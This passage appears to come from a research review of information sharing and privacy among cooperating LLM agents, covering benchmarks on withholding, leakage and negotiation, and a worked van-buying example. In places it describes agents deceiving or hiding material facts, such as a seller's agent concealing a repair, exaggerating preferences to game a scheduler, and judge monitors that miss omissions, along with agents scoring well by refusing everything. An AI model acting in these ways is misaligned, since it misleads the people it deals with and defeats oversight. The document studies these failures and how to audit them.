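Although the trained agents stated more of their private facts, a judge model marked 18.7 per cent of their conversations for withholding, compared with 18.5 per cent before training. The first measure is the share of facts that agents stated, whereas the second is the share of conversations in which the judge noticed withholding.

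A conversation can still be incomplete after most agents have improved. If four agents each held one private fact and stated it independently with the probability measured for Qwen3-8B, at least one fact would be missing from 78 per cent of conversations before training and 70 per cent afterwards.

On that basis, the judged rate should be far above 18.7 per cent, so the judge must have missed most of the omissions or not counted them as withholding. A judge that reads only the transcript can't detect a fact that nobody mentioned. The judged rate also combines HiddenBench with two other tasks. In one of them, MathChat, a single model solves problems with a program that runs its calculations, so it has no teammate to inform.

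The unchanged rate is therefore weak evidence that training left withholding as common as before. The count of facts is more convincing, although it accepts any message that contains 60 per cent of a fact's content words. A designer who wants to monitor withholding should compare messages with a record of what each agent held rather than rely on a judge's impression of the conversation.

### Asking, checking and choosing who speaks

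Agents can also get help while they work. In *Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry*, Peng, Ma and colleagues (2025) had two agents solve a puzzle by sorting objects into four bins. Each agent could reach only two of the bins and held some of the clues, such as that two objects belonged in the same row. The researchers fine-tuned models that could volunteer clues, ask for them, do both or do neither.

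They then added a verifier program. The model proposed four actions, and the verifier chose the first that broke no rule, repeated nothing and fitted everything the agent could deduce from its clues. The table gives success rates for Llama-3.1-8B when it reasoned in writing before each action.

| What the agents could do | Without verifier | With verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteer clues and ask for them | 58.7% | 89.3% |
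| Ask, and answer when asked | 56.7% | 82.7% |
| Volunteer only | 37.0% | 65.3% |
| Neither | 38.3% | 54.3% |

Across all the models, the verifier raised success by about 10 to 40 percentage points. When agents could both volunteer information and ask for it, the verifier also reduced the share of unanswered requests from 13 to 4 per cent.

Asking generally worked better than volunteering, because the partner then knew what information was missing and didn't have to guess. When agents could only volunteer clues and had no verifier, 79 per cent of the clues they shared were redundant. Partners also need matching abilities. When one agent could only volunteer and the other spoke up only when asked, they succeeded in just 41 per cent of games, even with the verifier.

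A high success rate doesn't prove that agents are communicating. The same Llama model, without written reasoning, solved 85 per cent of the puzzles when it couldn't communicate at all, because it could keep moving objects until they stayed in place. That strategy would be dangerous in work where mistakes are serious or permanent.

Few tasks have rules that a program can check so completely. For open discussions, Babu and colleagues built a controller, Consilience, that decides which agent speaks next and what to ask it. After every message, each agent estimates how likely each option is. If the group is confident but little evidence has been shared recently, the simplest version of the controller asks the agent that disagrees most to challenge the group's preferred option. If the discussion becomes repetitive, it asks the agent that has spoken least for a new fact.

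This controller averaged 83 per cent on HiddenBench across 12 models, compared with 26 per cent when agents took turns. Agents that had all the facts but did not discuss them averaged 70 per cent. The true gain may be smaller because the scores may cover different tasks. The controller's scores are all consistent with 45 tasks, and the others with 65 tasks run three times. On a second set of travel-planning problems, the controller scored 65 per cent and agents taking turns scored 50.

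Consilience works best when it draws out agents that have said little. Accuracy fell most when the team removed the instruction that asks such an agent for its most useful facts. However, the method takes a lot of computation because the system may have to try every possible instruction before choosing one.

### Conclusions are a poor substitute for evidence

Agents can save space by exchanging recommendations instead of evidence, but important facts may then never reach anyone who can use them. Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, prove this for a simple game with two possible actions, 0 and 1. Let b₁, b₂ and b₃ each be +1 or −1 at random. Alice knows b₁ and b₃, and Bob knows b₂. The probability that action 1 is correct is

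0.5 + 0.20b₁ + 0.15b₁b₂ + 0.10b₁b₂b₃.

Suppose b₁ and b₃ are +1 and b₂ is −1. The probability is 0.45, so action 0 is better. Alice doesn't know b₂, so she estimates 0.70 and recommends action 1. Bob infers b₁ from her recommendation and estimates 0.55, so he also recommends action 1. He would have done the same if b₂ were +1, so Alice learns nothing from his recommendation and stays with action 1. If Bob had said "55 per cent", she could have worked out b₂ and switched. With recommendations alone, the pair misses the better action a quarter of the time.

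The researchers then gave pairs of language models a maze in which each could see only half the cells. Over four rounds, the models exchanged either the next move they recommended or a probability for each move. For three of the four models, stated probabilities worked no better than recommendations. The team then used results from other mazes to correct the probabilities, so that moves rated at 70 per cent would be right about 70 per cent of the time. This at least doubled the models' success rate after four rounds, compared with uncorrected probabilities.

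Part of that improvement came from the mazes themselves, where the right move was down or right 97 per cent of the time. For GPT-5.4-nano, a crude rule excluding the other two directions worked about as well as the full correction. When Shi and colleagues had two of the models pass on their entire responses instead, success fell almost to zero, so longer messages are not necessarily more useful.

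Accurate probabilities can also leave out what matters, as in Chu and Shen's example of the two connectors. Agents should send the relevant facts when they are short enough. Corrected probabilities are a reasonable second choice when an agent's observations are too long or too hard for its partner to read.

### When an agent should keep a secret

An agent with access to information such as its client's medical history or maximum price should be designed to share each fact only with suitable receivers, rather than simply to disclose more. Under the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, sharing information is appropriate when it follows the norms of the setting in which a person first gave it. For example, a patient's diagnosis may go to a physician but not to a loan officer.

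*MAGPIE* (Juneja, Pasupulati and colleagues, 2025) tested this in 200 negotiations, each with three to seven agents whose private information affected what they could accept. A judge model then decided how much of that information a reader could infer from the messages. The table shows the share that leaked.

| Model | Agents not told what was private | Agents told what to protect |
|---|---|---|
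| GPT-5 | 35.1% | 25.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 35.7% | 31.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 39.5% | 32.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.0% | 50.7% |
| GPT-4 | 61.4% | 56.0% |

Most leaks were hints. GPT-5, for example, fully revealed only 5 per cent of the private facts when it knew what to protect. Juneja and colleagues suggest a trade-off between privacy and success, because agents generally met more of the task's conditions when they leaked more. Yet GPT-5 leaked least and generally had the highest task scores. No model's agreement rate exceeded 13.5 per cent, so secrecy can't have been the only obstacle.

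*Loose Lips* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) examines 4,410 conversations between agents with invented personal histories. For each task, another model had labelled which facts were appropriate to share. Models that shared more of the necessary facts usually leaked more of the inappropriate ones. Qwen3-4B with extended reasoning shared 40.5 per cent of the necessary facts and 4.0 per cent of the inappropriate ones, while Llama-3.1-8B shared 25.7 per cent and 0.9 per cent.

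Sharma and colleagues call this link a structural feature of current agents, but their results suggest it is looser. Llama-3.1-70B shared slightly more of the necessary facts than Qwen3-8B with extended reasoning (33.6 per cent compared with 33.0) and leaked less (1.5 compared with 2.2). Asking agents to consider who would receive each fact, and why, reduced leakage by a reported 61 per cent on average without reducing the necessary facts they shared. The effect varied widely between models.

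By contrast, telling agents to share everything the task needed raised leakage by 39 per cent, even though the same instruction prohibited sharing private information. Designers who use such an instruction to reduce omissions should therefore also measure leaks.

Results from stronger models are also evidence against a fixed trade-off between completing tasks and preventing leaks. In *AgentCIScope* (2026), agents built on Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-6 generally completed their tasks and leaked relatively little. Those built on recent Gemini models, Kimi K3 and Grok 4.6 often had similar success rates but leaked much more. The software that ran the agent also affected the results. Repeated runs exposed further leaks, so a single clean run does not show that an agent is safe.

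### What secrecy costs

*CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much secrecy hinders scheduling. Five agents with private calendars had to arrange five meetings, each with three participants. The study compared language models with fixed programs that revealed different amounts of information. A program that gave the organiser an estimate of how disruptive it would be to free each time slot scheduled every meeting. One that exchanged only proposals and replies scheduled 62 to 63 per cent, and one with the strictest privacy setting scheduled 46 to 49 per cent. The programs also followed different rules for choosing a time, so secrecy may not explain the whole difference.

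Among the language models, what an agent withheld mattered more than how much. GPT-5.4 Mini mentioned its own costs or constraints 6.3 per cent of the time, compared with 29.2 per cent for the other models. When some appointments were harder to move than others, GPT-5.4 Mini caused the most avoidable disruption and divided the burden least fairly. Llama 4 Maverick revealed even less about its calendar overall but did best on both measures.

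GPT-5.4 Mini may have obeyed its instructions more strictly than the other models did. The prompt told agents not to share their cost functions and to describe difficulty only in words. None of the models revealed why its client was busy, so coordination was possible without giving away the most sensitive details.

In a market, an agent usually has to keep its client's price limit and any urgency secret. The earlier bargaining experiments suggest that a leaked limit can be costly, and that a weak negotiator may get a better deal if it sends only numbers.

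Researchers have begun to vary what agents in markets know. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), models bargain over an item under four information conditions. In one, each knows the other's limit, and in another only the seller knows the other side's limit. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) varies the truthful information that market agents receive and compares their proposals with the final outcomes. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) treats selective disclosure as a skill to train, along with the willingness to reject a bad deal.

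### An example with three agents

Suppose a bakery wants to buy a used van. Its agent may pay up to $20,000 and knows that the bakery needs the van by Friday. The seller's agent may accept $17,000 or more and has a record of a gearbox repair, which the marketplace requires it to disclose. A scheduling agent shared by both sides has to arrange a viewing.

| Information | Who should receive it | How to check |
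|---|---|---|
| The bakery's price limit and deadline | Only the bakery's agent | Change them, repeat the negotiation and compare the messages |
| The seller's lowest price | Only the seller's agent | Do the same for the seller |
| The gearbox repair | The bakery's agent, before any offer is binding | Compare the records the seller's agent opened with those it sent |
| How inconvenient each viewing time is | The scheduling agent | Search the scheduling agent's outgoing messages |
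| Why a client is busy | Only that client's agent | Change the reason and confirm that no message changes |
| Every offer | Both clients | Compare the log of offers with the agents' reports |

A designer could test whether the bakery's agent protects the price limit by running the negotiation many times, with a limit of $20,000 in some runs and $24,000 in others, while keeping the seller's offers the same. A third model would then try to guess the limit from the messages and counteroffers. If it is right clearly more than half the time, the agent is leaking information. The test should stop before the seller offers a price between the two limits, because the agent should accept such an offer under one limit and refuse it under the other.

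The bakery's agent can keep the limit secret without lying by declining to answer if the seller's agent asks for it. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) checks confidentiality separately from candour, which rules out false factual claims on the client's behalf. It also checks loyalty to the client's limits, staying within the agent's authority and persistence when the other side stalls. It defines all five duties as events that a program can look for in a log.

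The gearbox repair calls for stronger measures, because the seller's agent would profit from hiding it. The marketplace could require a signed record from the garage and block the sale until the bakery's agent has received it. If garages send their records directly to the marketplace, the seller's agent can't pretend that no record exists.

The scheduling agent needs to receive each side's free times and how inconvenient each one is. Suppose the bakery rates Wednesday, Thursday and Friday morning at 1, 2 and 3 for inconvenience, and the seller rates them at 3, 1 and 1. The totals are 4, 3 and 4, so the scheduling agent should choose Thursday. If it received only the free times, it couldn't identify the best one, because both sides are free on all three days. It should announce only the chosen time. If it passed on the bakery's full list, the seller's agent might infer the deadline, since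 every time on the list falls before the weekend.

Either side could exaggerate how inconvenient other days are to get the day it prefers. Zou and colleagues set this problem aside by assuming that both sides report truthfully. The scheduling agent could limit this exaggeration by allowing each side to give only one time the highest rating.

An audit should cover messages to the scheduling agent as well as those between the buyer's and seller's agents. *AgentLeak* (2026) measures leakage separately for each channel, including internal messages between agents. The audit should also include cases where the agent should share information, such as when the bakery's owner asks it for a summary of their own notes on the purchase. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) includes such requests so that an agent can't get a perfect score by refusing everything.
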